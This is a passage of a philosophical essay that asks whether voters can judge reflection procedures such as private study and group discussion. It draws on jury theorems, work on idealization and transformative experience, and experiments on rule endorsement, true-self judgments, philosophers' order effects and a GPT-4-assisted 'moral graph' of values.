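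Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can advise a person but can't choose for her, and that some of her choices create her values rather than reveal them. If that is true of idealization procedures, part of the question on the ballot has no correct answer until voters give it one, and a jury theorem can't apply to that part. But Carlsmith is criticizing a view that rejects independent standards. Someone who believes there is such a standard can accept his argument and still need to know whether voters can detect it.

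### Why self-ratification is too easy

A self-ratifying procedure is one that people endorse once they have been through it. Carlsmith argues that far too many procedures would pass this test, which might otherwise seem to end the regress because the idealized person would endorse the procedure that produced her. Whatever values a procedure gives someone, she will probably think well of it for having led her to them. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as the moment she saw the light.

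His less extreme example is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without stating anything false. An altruist who hears about its effect has to decide whether to read it. She can predict that she would be glad to have read it and still not know whether it would enlighten or corrupt her.

The same problem arises if organizers put some people through private study and others through group discussion, then ask all of them to vote. Ignoring differences within each group, there are four possible results:

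| Most people who studied alone prefer | Most people who joined discussions prefer | Which procedures ratify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Private study | Group discussion | Both |
| Private study | Private study | Private study |
| Group discussion | Group discussion | Group discussion |
| Group discussion | Private study | Neither |

When people endorse whichever of the two procedures they went through, the organizers can decide the result by choosing how many people to put through each. If 70 people join discussions, 30 study alone and all of them vote for what they did, discussion wins by 70 to 30. Swapping the numbers makes private study win.

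Groups of equal size would remove this bias but leave another. Suppose 50 people take part in discussions and 50 study alone. If 90 percent of the first group endorse discussion and 80 percent of the second endorse private study, discussion gets 45 votes from its own participants and 10 from the others, and wins 55 to 45. It wins because it produced fewer dissenters, but a successful program of indoctrination would produce none and so would also win.

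The result is more informative when one group rejects its own procedure. If people who have spent years in discussion now think they should have studied alone, and the people who did study alone agree, that is a real reason to favor private study. It isn't proof, because both procedures might have given everyone the same exaggerated taste for solitary theorizing. Somebody also has to decide how much this second vote should count, and the values of the people who decide won't have been idealized.

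Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, explains why Rosati doubts that completing both procedures would make someone a better judge of them. A person can compare licorice and peach ice cream by trying both, because eating one doesn't change her tastes. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, she must already be one sort of person, and to fully appreciate a life of stubborn insensitivity, she must be another. An adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled personality from which to prefer either.

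Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that seems right. Years of study and years of discussion also differ less than those two lives do. But the order might still matter. Someone who studies alone first may enter the discussion with convictions too firm for others to change, while someone who joins the discussion first may spend her years alone repeating the group's arguments to herself.

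### What a 60 percent vote reveals about the voters

If there is an independent fact about which procedure is correct, the third kind of circularity takes a statistical form. As in Goodin's example, if 60 percent vote for group discussion, voters' competence could be 0.6 if discussion is correct or 0.4 if it is not, and we cannot tell which from counting votes.

Romeijn and Atkinson (2011), in *Learning juror competence*, nevertheless show that we can learn something about voters' competence from a vote. Most jury theorems treat competence, or at least its probability distribution, as fixed. Romeijn and Atkinson instead start with all competence levels in a range equally likely, use the vote to update those probabilities, and then calculate how likely the majority is to be right.

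Atkinson and Romeijn's 2009 preprint, *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, compares a jury of 10 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 100 that votes to convict by 56 to 44. If every juror has the same known competence, and it is the same whichever verdict is correct, the strength of the evidence depends only on the absolute margin, as Christian List had emphasized. The divided jury's margin is 12 votes and the unanimous jury's is 10, so the divided jury provides stronger evidence. That seems odd, because a close vote suggests that jurors found the case hard. When competence is unknown, the unanimous jury is right with probability 0.9995 and the divided jury with probability only about 0.88.

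They also show that if the margin stays at 12 votes while the jury grows without limit, the probability that the majority is right falls towards one half. If the percentage lead stays the same instead, the probability rises towards 1. By this calculation, a national vote of 60% to 40% would be almost conclusive.

But the model assumes that competence lies between one half and 1. The vote can therefore be used to estimate how far above chance the voters are, but not whether they are above chance at all, which is in doubt when they vote on idealization.

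We can extend the model to include the doubt. Let *a* be the probability, before the vote, that voters are better than chance. If they are, their competence is equally likely to be anywhere from one half to 1, and if they aren't, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to one half. Suppose also that the two procedures are equally likely to be correct, and that voters' competence doesn't depend on which one is. If the original model gives the majority a probability *P* of being right, the extended model gives it

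$$aP+(1-a)(1-P)$$

| Probability beforehand that voters beat chance | Majority right after 56 to 44 | Majority right after 10 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | almost 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

As the vote becomes more decisive, the majority's chance of being right levels off at *a*, the probability that voters are better than chance. Someone who thinks voters are as likely to be worse than chance as better should learn nothing from the result about which procedure is better, however many people vote. Someone who thinks voters have only a 30 percent chance of being better than chance should treat a landslide for discussion as evidence for private study. The result doesn't change *a* itself, because under these assumptions good and bad judges are equally likely to produce any given result.

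The count can change *a* for someone who already has an opinion about the procedures. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that discussion is correct and has no idea whether voters are good judges. If a large majority chooses discussion, she should become 90 percent sure that the voters are good judges but remain 90 percent sure that discussion is correct. She judged the voters by her own answer, so their agreement is no further evidence for it.

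Atkinson and Romeijn, who keep the assumption that jurors vote independently, also warn that a unanimous vote in a small jury may come from groupthink instead of competence.

### Rosati and ordinary good conditions

Rosati herself offered a way to connect idealized judgment with a person's present concerns. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) describes two requirements that Rosati sets for something to be good for a person. First, the person would want it for her actual self if she were judging under ideal conditions, as someone about to take her actual self's place. Second, the actual person must care, under ordinary good conditions, about what she would want under the ideal ones. Ordinary good conditions exclude sleep, drunkenness, delusion, intense emotion and clinical depression.

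This is a view about what is good for a person, but it suggests a test for idealization procedures. A calm, sober voter asks whether she cares what she would conclude after private study, and likewise after group discussion. She doesn't have to predict those conclusions or agree with them. The test stops the regress because we can describe ordinary good conditions without first choosing an idealization procedure. It also excludes brainwashing, since hardly anyone who is thinking clearly cares what she would want after being brainwashed.

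However, the test can't settle the choice between the two options on the ballot. Hawkins reads Rosati's view as giving only a necessary condition, and most people would care to some extent about the conclusions they would reach by either procedure.

It may also give the wrong result for the people who most need to change. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to understand how this hurts them. A fully informed version of her would need that empathy. But the actual woman may not care what her empathetic version wants, much as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it just because an imaginary version of her would. If years of discussion would give her empathy, she may reject the discussion because she lacks it.

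Hawkins describes two cases in which a person would have to change in order to benefit. Maud is a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. If hedonism is true, and only pleasure makes a life go well, she would benefit greatly from changing her beliefs, but she does not want to. Martha is an artist who suffers from recurrent depression. Medication would let her have healthy relationships and succeed at other things, but it would change her personality slightly and make her much less creative. Even if her life would be better overall, she may not identify with the person who would lead it, so knowing the facts may not motivate her to take the medication.

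Rosati could reply that Maud and Martha might still care about what they would want under ideal conditions, even though they don't care about the benefits themselves. Hawkins thinks no theory could guarantee that they would, and doubts that an idealized self would reliably recognize what is good for the actual one. For a public vote, Rosati's test is more useful as a safeguard. It would sometimes reject a helpful procedure, but it would stop officials from imposing one whose conclusions mean nothing to the person.

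### How beginners choose between experts

People often judge matters they don't understand by deciding whom to trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts is more credible. He identifies five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two rivals give, whether other experts agree with them, assessments of the rivals' expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

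Most of these are harder to use when the experts are advising on how to reflect. A layperson who can't follow a technical argument may still notice which expert answers objections more quickly and smoothly. But years of discussion train people to answer objections this way, so a public debate between advocates of discussion and advocates of private study would tend to favor the advocates of discussion, even if private study were better.

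The number of people who agree can also be misleading. Goldman argues that a hundred followers who believe whatever their guru tells them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. People who have all been through the same procedure may likewise agree about it because of how it changed them.

Advisers' biases are easier to assess. Voters can find out who sells meditation retreats or runs discussion courses and discount their advice somewhat.

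A good track record is usually the most persuasive evidence that an adviser can be trusted, but advisers who recommend reflection procedures can't easily show that people ended up with better values. Voters can at least check whether an adviser correctly predicted how many participants would drop out, or how many factual mistakes the participants would correct.

Another worry is that applying these criteria well may take expertise. A beginner who doesn't know which credentials matter or which objections are serious can apply all five badly.

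### Experiences that change the person who judges

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that imagining how good each future would be for us, our usual way of deciding, fails for some choices, such as whether to have a first child. Becoming a parent teaches people what it is like, which they couldn't have known before, and it can also change what they care about most. A childless person therefore lacks the experience she needs to imagine life as a parent, and she doesn't know whether to judge the two futures by her present preferences or the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that she might instead choose based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

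Long reflection could be transformative in both ways. A voter who has never spent years in argument may not know what it is like to live with every belief open to challenge, and she may come out with different priorities. Experiments give some evidence about how well people predict changes in their values, but Paul's argument would apply even to someone who correctly predicted that she would lose her faith, because she would still have to decide whether to count that as a loss.

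Paul's argument is weaker against the public vote than against a private choice, for two reasons. First, nearly everyone has some experience of thinking alone and of arguing with others, but no one can briefly try out being a parent. Second, a person deciding whether to have a child wants to know how it would be for her, and she may not be able to learn that from the average experience of other parents. A voter choosing one procedure for a whole country needs to know how it would affect people in general, so averages are the right kind of evidence. If 30 percent of participants in long discussions say they gave in just to end an argument, that is relevant to her vote even if she doesn't know whether she would do the same.

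But if discussion makes people less religious and more concerned about strangers, she can't tell from the averages whether this is good. Asking participants how satisfied they are brings back the problem of self-ratification. And if she follows Paul's suggestion and votes for the procedure whose results she is most curious about, she isn't trying to answer the question that a jury theorem assumes voters are trying to answer.

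The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a partial answer in *Aspiration* (2018). She points out that people work towards values they don't yet have. A student takes a music class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, although it still bores her. She can't fully state her reason, because she would need to love the music to understand that reason. She knows that her grasp is poor and takes the class to improve it. Callard argues that this can be rational, and that a person becomes someone new through a long effort in which her understanding and her values grow together.

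A voter can have a reason for choosing a reflection procedure without completely understanding good reflection. She may have noticed that she is fairer after talking to people she dislikes, and she may want to become fairer still without being able to say exactly what that involves. This answers the objection that she must either fully judge the procedure's result now or choose blindly.

This doesn't guarantee that the music student will choose well. A recruit to a cult may also believe that she is slowly learning to appreciate something, and if the person she becomes gets to judge whether the effort succeeded, she will say it did. The music student has some protection, because she can compare her teacher's views with those of other listeners, and she can leave. Voting adds a difficulty that Callard's cases don't have. The student chose the class for herself, but a majority that votes for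 discussion would also commit people who don't want to become the kind of person that discussion produces.

### Comparing procedures and improving them in steps

Carlsmith's regress arises for someone who wants a fully ideal procedure, one that leaves no mistake for a longer process to catch. Voters choosing between two procedures only need to judge which is better, and they could do that without knowing what an ideal procedure would be. For example, they could judge that a discussion in which everyone hears the strongest objections is better than one in which the chair silences critics, even if neither is ideal.

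Procedures are easiest to compare when they differ in only one respect, but private study and group discussion differ in many. If discussion corrects more errors but also produces more conformity, the voter needs to know how many corrected errors make up for one sound conviction that someone abandons to avoid conflict.

Voters could also approve only the first six months of a procedure that would last for decades, look at the results, and then decide whether to continue. A trial could assign volunteers at random to study or discussion and compare the groups by criteria fixed beforehand. Participants would gain experience in small amounts, as Callard's student does, and could stop.

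Repeated approval can also mislead. Imagine a man who thinks that an animal's pain matters 10 percent as much as similar pain in a human being. Each year of discussion raises the figure by 5 percentage points, and each year he looks back and approves of the change. After 18 years he counts the two equally. He may have corrected an old prejudice in manageable steps, or he may have drifted to a view that he would have had good reason to reject at the start. We can't tell which from his 18 approvals, because the earlier steps had already changed the values he was judging by.

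Carlsmith similarly imagines a ghostly copy of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, and then a whole civilization of such ghosts exploring what there is to value. He trusts the early ghosts, who are much like him. As they become stranger, he loses confidence that they are still right by his standards, and eventually he is unsure that the question of whether they are right has an answer.

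It would help to keep some people out of the trial and ask them to judge how the participants' views changed. These outsiders will share the participants' original prejudices, so their disapproval wouldn't prove that the participants had gone wrong. But if the participants can explain their new views and persuade a fair number of outsiders within a few hours, drift becomes a less likely explanation for the change. In Yudkowsky's terms, the participants would still be a short distance from the outsiders.

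### Whether reputable procedures would converge

The choice would matter less if both procedures led to the same values. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that the order in which people read books and encounter objections makes little difference to the values they end up with, so long as they avoid obvious mistakes.

Convergence would make a bad choice less harmful, but it wouldn't make voters any better at choosing. If study and discussion led people to the same conclusion on nine moral questions out of ten, the wrong procedure could do harm only on the tenth. That harm would be small if the question were a point of etiquette, but it could be large if the question were whether the suffering of billions of farm animals counts.

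William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that we shouldn't expect most people in future societies to arrive at the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, even if they have much better opportunities to reflect. Convergence seems even less likely if no moral truth exists, because people who start with different values may then have no reason to end up in agreement, even if they reason without error.

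Procedures could also agree because the same distortion affects them all. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, however carefully each one proceeds. His idealized selves would then all agree, but he could still wonder whether they had all gone wrong. A common cause like this would make agreement between two procedures much weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

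Betting on convergence is safe only for voters whose values are still largely unformed. The argument for the bet is that people gain by reflecting if all good procedures lead to the same place, and lose nothing if they don't, because then no end point has a better claim than any other. But if procedures diverge, a woman who is firmly committed to caring for her disabled brother could go through one that happens to weaken the commitment. By her present values that is a serious loss, and the end point she reached would have no special authority.

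Partial convergence among a person's idealized versions is more plausible than full convergence, and can still be useful. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible idealized version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can reject those aims now without deciding which version to trust.

### Where present judgment is good enough

The same reasoning applies to procedures. Nearly everyone now rejects a procedure that relies on threats or false information. People who had completed private study or group discussion would very probably reject it too, and it would fail most independent standards that anyone has reason to accept. When the possible standards agree, voters can answer correctly without settling which standard is correct.

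Voters also have relevant experience. Most people have believed a lie and later found out, or have agreed to something under pressure and regretted it once the pressure ended. These experiences gave them feedback on deception and pressure that they lack for decades of reflection.

Voters also have a reason to distrust such methods regardless of their results. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. Threats can make people profess almost any belief, and invented statistics can support almost any conclusion. The test isn't perfect, because people would also have come to love a different home town if they had grown up there, and few of them think they were manipulated into loving their own. But voters can apply the test before anyone has been through the procedure.

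These considerations affect what value to give *a*, the probability that voters beat chance. Someone might reasonably set it at 0.95 for the question of whether a reflection procedure may use false information, and a large majority against allowing this would then be right with a probability of about 0.95. She might set it at only 0.55 for the choice between private study and group discussion, and an equally large majority would then be right with a probability of about 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. Both figures are guesses, but there are good reasons to put the first much higher than the second.

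Private study and group discussion can both be honest and free of threats but lead a person to weigh the same considerations differently. Suppose a woman believes she has a religious duty to forgive a man who wronged her family. If she studies alone for years, she keeps the belief, having found an answer to every objection she could think of. If she instead spends those years in discussion with others, she gives it up, because her sister's anger comes to seem more important than her answers to the objections. Neither version of her is wrong about the facts. A voter judging which one reflected better has to decide how much authority the sister's anger should have, and a voter who has studied alone for years may decide this differently from one who has spent years in discussion.

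Some cases fall between these two kinds. A person who has to defend her views against ten opponents every evening may give in from exhaustion, even though nobody threatens her. A reading list for private study can omit the best objections even if everything on it is true. Most voters could judge a rule that lets anyone leave a discussion without penalty, or one that requires reading lists to include opposing views. They would find it much harder to judge whether the person who left her ten opponents had escaped unfair pressure or avoided a good argument.

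## Experiments on how people judge their own values and reflection

To measure voters' competence directly, researchers would have to ask people to choose between private study and group discussion, then check the choices against an independent standard. Experiments on narrower tasks give indirect evidence. Some show that people can recognize a good rule and fix choices that break it. Others suggest that people underestimate how much they will change, or that they see their own values in someone else's "true self."

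### Whether people correct choices that break their own rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first decided which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. One rule was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone with the same two preferences should prefer C to A.

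On average, about 85 percent of participants accepted a real rule and about 10 percent accepted the opposite of one. They then faced 33 lottery problems, many of which the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

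Finally, participants saw each conflict between the rules they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In the 468 conflicts with real rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases and dropped the rule in only 13 percent. They left 37 percent of the conflicts alone, perhaps partly because they were tired. In a version with more conflicts to review, the share they left alone rose from 33 percent at the first opportunity to 65 percent at the last.

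These results are somewhat encouraging for a vote on reflection procedures. People recognized sensible rules in the abstract, and many corrected themselves once they saw that their choices conflicted with those rules, but they rarely avoided the conflict without help. A voter may likewise accept that a good procedure exposes people to serious objections, then vote for one that doesn't. Showing her the conflict before she votes might help more than arguing for a principle she already accepts.

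The overall figures hide large differences between rules:

| Rule | What it requires | Changed choices to fit the rule | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, you also pick A from A and B | 78% of 63 conflicts | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | If you prefer A to B once, you always do | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
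| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both doesn't change which you prefer | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery doesn't change which you prefer | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | You prefer A if it gives a better chance than B of beating any given sum | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed these data one rule at a time. For only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, they found good evidence that people revising their choices favor the real rule over its opposite. They also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, which confirmed the original results but with smaller effects. They suggest that people may not notice when they have broken the more complicated rules, even after someone points it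 out.

Their negative results deserve some caution because few people accepted the opposite rules. For the consistency rule, the comparison rests on only seven conflicts with its opposite. The evidence on independence is stronger. Bayle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people kept breaking this rule even after reading arguments for it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, with 500 participants, also points this way. It tested only independence, which 75 percent of participants accepted and 25 percent accepted the opposite of. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule 31 percent of the time, both for independence and for its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck think that online participants paid less attention. But voters will often have to judge reflection procedures with no more attention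 than that, and it is surely harder to see whether a procedure weakens sound convictions than to see a violation of transitivity.

### When people break a rule on purpose

Some people break a rule because they don't accept it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that involves regret. Two lotteries each pay €30 with probability 0.20. The first also pays €9 with probability 0.42, and the second pays €9 with probability 0.38. Otherwise both pay nothing. The first is slightly better, but the same random draw settles both lotteries, and 20 percent of the time the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who dreads that outcome might choose the second lottery even though she understands the odds. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42 percent of 90 people chose the worse lottery.

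Herweg and colleagues let participants revise all their decisions, not just those that conflicted. They called a violation a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the rule and changing her choice to fit it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and keeping her choice. About a quarter of the observed behavior fell clearly into one of these categories, and of those violations, about 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes.

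Nielsen and Rehbeck had counted only conflicts with rules that people accepted at the start, so the results could differ partly because the two teams counted different people. But Herweg and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds when they apply the earlier method to their own data. They had deliberately displayed the lotteries in a way that made regret easy to anticipate. The way an experimenter presents a choice therefore partly determines how often people appear to be mistaken.

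How arguments are presented also affects people's judgments. In earlier studies that Herweg and colleagues review, people read arguments for and against breaking a rule in a particular case, and often found the arguments for breaking it more persuasive. A campaign about reflection could have the same effect. Most people might agree that a good procedure should expose everyone to criticism, then change their minds after reading about a grieving widow who has to defend her faith every evening. The general principle and the particular case each draw attention to something the other leaves out, so it isn't obvious which reaction voters should trust.

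In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, presenting the same underlying choice in different forms. They then showed the students where their answers disagreed and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all of the standard rules of rational choice, which the students were never shown.

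According to Herweg and colleagues, Benjamin's team suspects that Nielsen and Rehbeck's method overstates the appeal of the rules. Stating a plausible rule already argues for it, and participants saw no argument against it. The Cornell survey avoids this problem, but the students' answers did not affect their pensions, and students at a selective university may be unusually willing to make their answers consistent.

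Reconsidering may also change what people want. According to a summary of an earlier draft, posted by the University of Michigan for a seminar, the students' "reasoned" choices may show less risk aversion than their original ones. If so, the few minutes of reconsideration that made their answers more consistent may also have led them to take more risk with their savings. Years of reflection could change people's priorities much more.

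### Endorsing a change and being right about it

In all three experiments, the participant decides whether her first choice was a mistake. That is reasonable for choices between lotteries. If she sees that her choices conflict, understands why and prefers to change one, an economist has little reason to insist that her original choice was better. But using the same test for an idealization procedure would assume that people judge changes in their own values correctly, which is the point in question. People may endorse such a change and still be wrong about whether it was a good one.

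Consistency doesn't remove this problem, since people can often become consistent in more than one way. Suppose a man believes that equal pain matters equally whoever feels it, and also that the pain of pigs hardly matters. After reflecting, he might start to care about pigs, or he might give up the principle. Either change would remove the conflict, and he might sincerely endorse either. He would get the same score in both cases if an experiment recorded only whether he had become consistent and was satisfied.

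A person's endorsement of a change is evidence that the change was good only if people endorse good changes more often than bad ones. The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment let us estimate this for lotteries, because nearly everyone can see that those rules are bad. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of conflicts with a real rule, but in only 20 percent of conflicts with an opposite one. If a conflict is equally likely to involve either kind of rule, and we know only that the participant changed her choices to fit it, the probability that the rule was real is 0.47/(0.47 + 0.20), or about 0.70. In the online experiment, the two percentages were equal, so knowing that she changed her choices would leave the probability at 0.50.

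A similar test for reflection would need some changes in values that are clearly good and others that are clearly bad. Researchers could find a few, such as giving up a prejudice based on a false statistic, or acquiring one from an invented statistic. If people judged these cases correctly, that would show they can recognize plain deception, but not that they can choose between two honest procedures.

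### Whether people foresee how much they will change

Voters also need some idea of how reflection would change people. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past decade or how much they expected them to change over the next. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on.

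For personality, the effect was statistically clear but modest. Whether people were looking back or ahead accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in how much change they reported or predicted. But even a modest error matters in a national vote if most voters make it in the same direction.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves, and said the illusion would be more convincing with data on actual change. A gap between memory and prediction doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Suppose people change by 8 points per decade on some scale, remember changing by 12 and expect to change by 8. Their predictions are then correct, and their only error is to exaggerate how much they changed in the past. To separate the two errors, researchers would have to record people's predictions and then measure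 the same people again ten years later.

If people do underestimate how much they will change, the error favors one procedure only if they underestimate change more for that procedure than for the other. Someone who expects both private study and group discussion to leave her much as she is now may think the vote is unimportant. But many people might expect to change in a group and not while studying alone. Those who dislike the idea of changing would then vote for private study, although it might change them just as much.

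The study also concerns ordinary life, in which people don't usually set out to change their values. Someone who signs up for ten years of reflection presumably expects it to change hers somewhat. She may still be wrong about the direction, and knowing roughly how much people change in a decade wouldn't tell her whether she would become more or less religious.

### Why voters may see their own values in other people

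A person choosing a procedure for the whole country has to judge how reflection would change other people and which of those changes would bring them closer to what they really value. Research on the "true self" suggests that people base the second judgment partly on their own values.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to think everyone is good deep down. In their first study, observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad. The second study replicated this result and showed that observers' own moral values influenced what they took to be the other person's true self. Suppose a conservative Christian man is attracted to other men but believes that acting on this would be a sin. Even if two observers agree on every fact about his life, one who sees nothing wrong with homosexuality will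 tend to find his true self in the attraction, while one who thinks it wrong will tend to find it in the belief.

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, connect this tendency with several other judgments. People's moral opinions affect what they think another person values, whether they think she is happy, and whether they think she has shown weakness of will or deserves praise. The researchers explain all of these judgments by people's beliefs about her true self. Similarly, when liberals and conservatives explain why someone supports the rival ideology, both tend to play down the person's own part and emphasize her surroundings.

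These results suggest that errors in a vote on idealization would correlate with voters' existing values. Suppose years of group discussion make people less willing to punish criminals harshly, and the public knows this. A voter who already favors milder punishment will tend to think that discussion brings out what people really value, while one who favors harsh punishment will tend to think that the group has worn them down. Both sincerely want other people to reach their true values, and neither is trying to impose her own. But each can predict her own verdict on the discussion from her opinion about punishment, without learning anything about how the discussion worked.

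If 40 percent of the public favors milder punishment and every voter judges like this, discussion gets 40 percent of the vote whether or not it is the correct procedure.

Probably only some voters would judge in this way. Let *s* be their share of the electorate and *m* the share of them who approve of the change that discussion produces. Let everyone else judge independently with competence *p*. If discussion is correct, the expected share of correct votes is

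$$sm+(1-s)p$$

When *m* is below one half and *p* is above it, this stays above one half as long as

$$s<\frac{p-\tfrac12}{p-m}$$

With *m* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.6, discussion is expected to win unless at least half of the electorate judges by its existing values. If the other voters are right only 52 percent of the time, that threshold falls to about 17 percent. When *m* is above one half, voters who judge by their existing values help discussion win, whether or not it is the better procedure.

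The true-self experiments were about individuals, not the effects of long reflection, so they don't show what *s* would be. A long account of how someone changed her mind might also weaken the habit. Still, the experiments give some reason to ask each voter which procedure would suit her, rather than which would suit the country, because she would then have less need to guess at other people's true selves. But the personal question produces smaller margins when different procedures suit different people, and its advantage has to outweigh that.

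### Whether philosophers judge more reliably

Moral philosophers might be good experts to consult about reflection, since they spend their careers examining moral arguments. This training might be expected to make them less prone to order effects, and experiments have tested whether it does. An order effect occurs when people judge the same cases differently depending on which they read first. For example, someone may judge it worse to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one if she has first read about pushing a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

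Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral cases in different orders. The cases concerned well-known questions, such as whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other groups. It also substantially influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

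A follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), also tested for framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same outcomes when the wording changes, such as from lives saved to lives lost. The philosophers showed substantial order and framing effects and did no better than academics from other fields. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions or descriptions of the case, but this didn't reduce either effect. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings about order.

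These experiments can reveal errors even when the correct answer is unknown. Suppose 60 percent of philosophers call an action permissible when they read the cases in one order, and 45 percent do in the other order. If the two groups are large and randomly chosen, at least 15 percent of philosophers would change their answer if the order changed. The correct answer, if there is one, presumably doesn't depend on the order, so these philosophers would be wrong in one of the two orders. If half read each order, at least 7.5 percent of all answers are therefore wrong, whichever answer is correct.

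That is only a minimum, and it doesn't show that philosophers are worse than chance. They may also be better than other people at noticing a bad argument, which these experiments didn't measure. The forced delay resembles a very short period of private study, but it is little evidence of what years of study would do. Still, the results are a good reason not to give philosophers extra votes on the assumption that training has made their moral judgments steadier. The result about principles is a particular problem for letting philosophers write the criteria for a ballot, because the criteria might depend on which examples they had discussed first.

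Randomizing the order of arguments can partly remedy order effects in a public vote. It doesn't make any voter more reliable, but it keeps the same error from affecting everyone at once. Suppose that 57 percent of voters choose the correct procedure after hearing the case for it first, but only 47 percent do after hearing the case for its rival first. If a national campaign presents the rival's case first to everyone, the wrong procedure wins. If officials randomize the order in the leaflets they send out, the expected share is 52 percent, and the correct procedure will almost certainly win in a large electorate.

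### Asking the public which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked ordinary people to judge changes in values, which is much closer to the ballot on idealization than choosing lotteries is. They wanted to collect values that developers could use to train language models. They recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.

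A chatbot running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then asked each participant what a good answer should take into account. If a participant offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder," the chatbot might ask what good thing the rule protected, or about a time when they had lived by the value behind it. It used the replies to draft a "values card," a short list of what the participant pays attention to when making such a choice and considers worthwhile for its own sake. About 97 percent of participants reached the point of having a card.

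Klingefjord and colleagues then compared the values. They call one value wiser than another, in a given context, if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might clarify what was important about the second, or balance the second against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Participants read three of these stories and said whether each person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers recorded the new value as wiser than the old one for that context.

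The result was a "moral graph," a network of 85 values with 100 such comparisons between them. The researchers identified the leading values with PageRank, a method Google developed for ranking web pages. Under this method, if some participants judge value A wiser than B and others judge C wiser than A, then C also benefits from the votes for A over B.

Participants from across the political spectrum produced a surprisingly coherent graph, with only one small cycle in which following the judgments of greater wisdom leads back to the starting point. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that people can evaluate moral reasoning without having lived through it. If they are right, this supports the case for a vote on reflection, since voters would have to do much the same thing.

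But GPT-4 wrote all the stories and was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. If the model consistently favors some values over others, its stories could produce a coherent graph even if participants approved of nearly every story they read. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and say future work should measure how far a convincing story can sway people. They also left out conflicts between values that they couldn't resolve, about 4 percent of the time, which makes the graph look slightly more harmonious than the participants were.

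Telling each story in both directions would provide a useful check, much as the opposite rules did in the lottery experiments. Suppose 80 percent of readers say that a woman grew wiser when she moved from loyalty to honesty, and another random group reads an equally skillful story in which she moves from honesty to loyalty. If only 30 percent of the second group say she grew wiser, readers are responding to the values, but if 75 percent do, they are responding mostly to the storytelling. Even the first result wouldn't prove that honesty is wiser, because a public prejudiced against loyalty would give the same answers.

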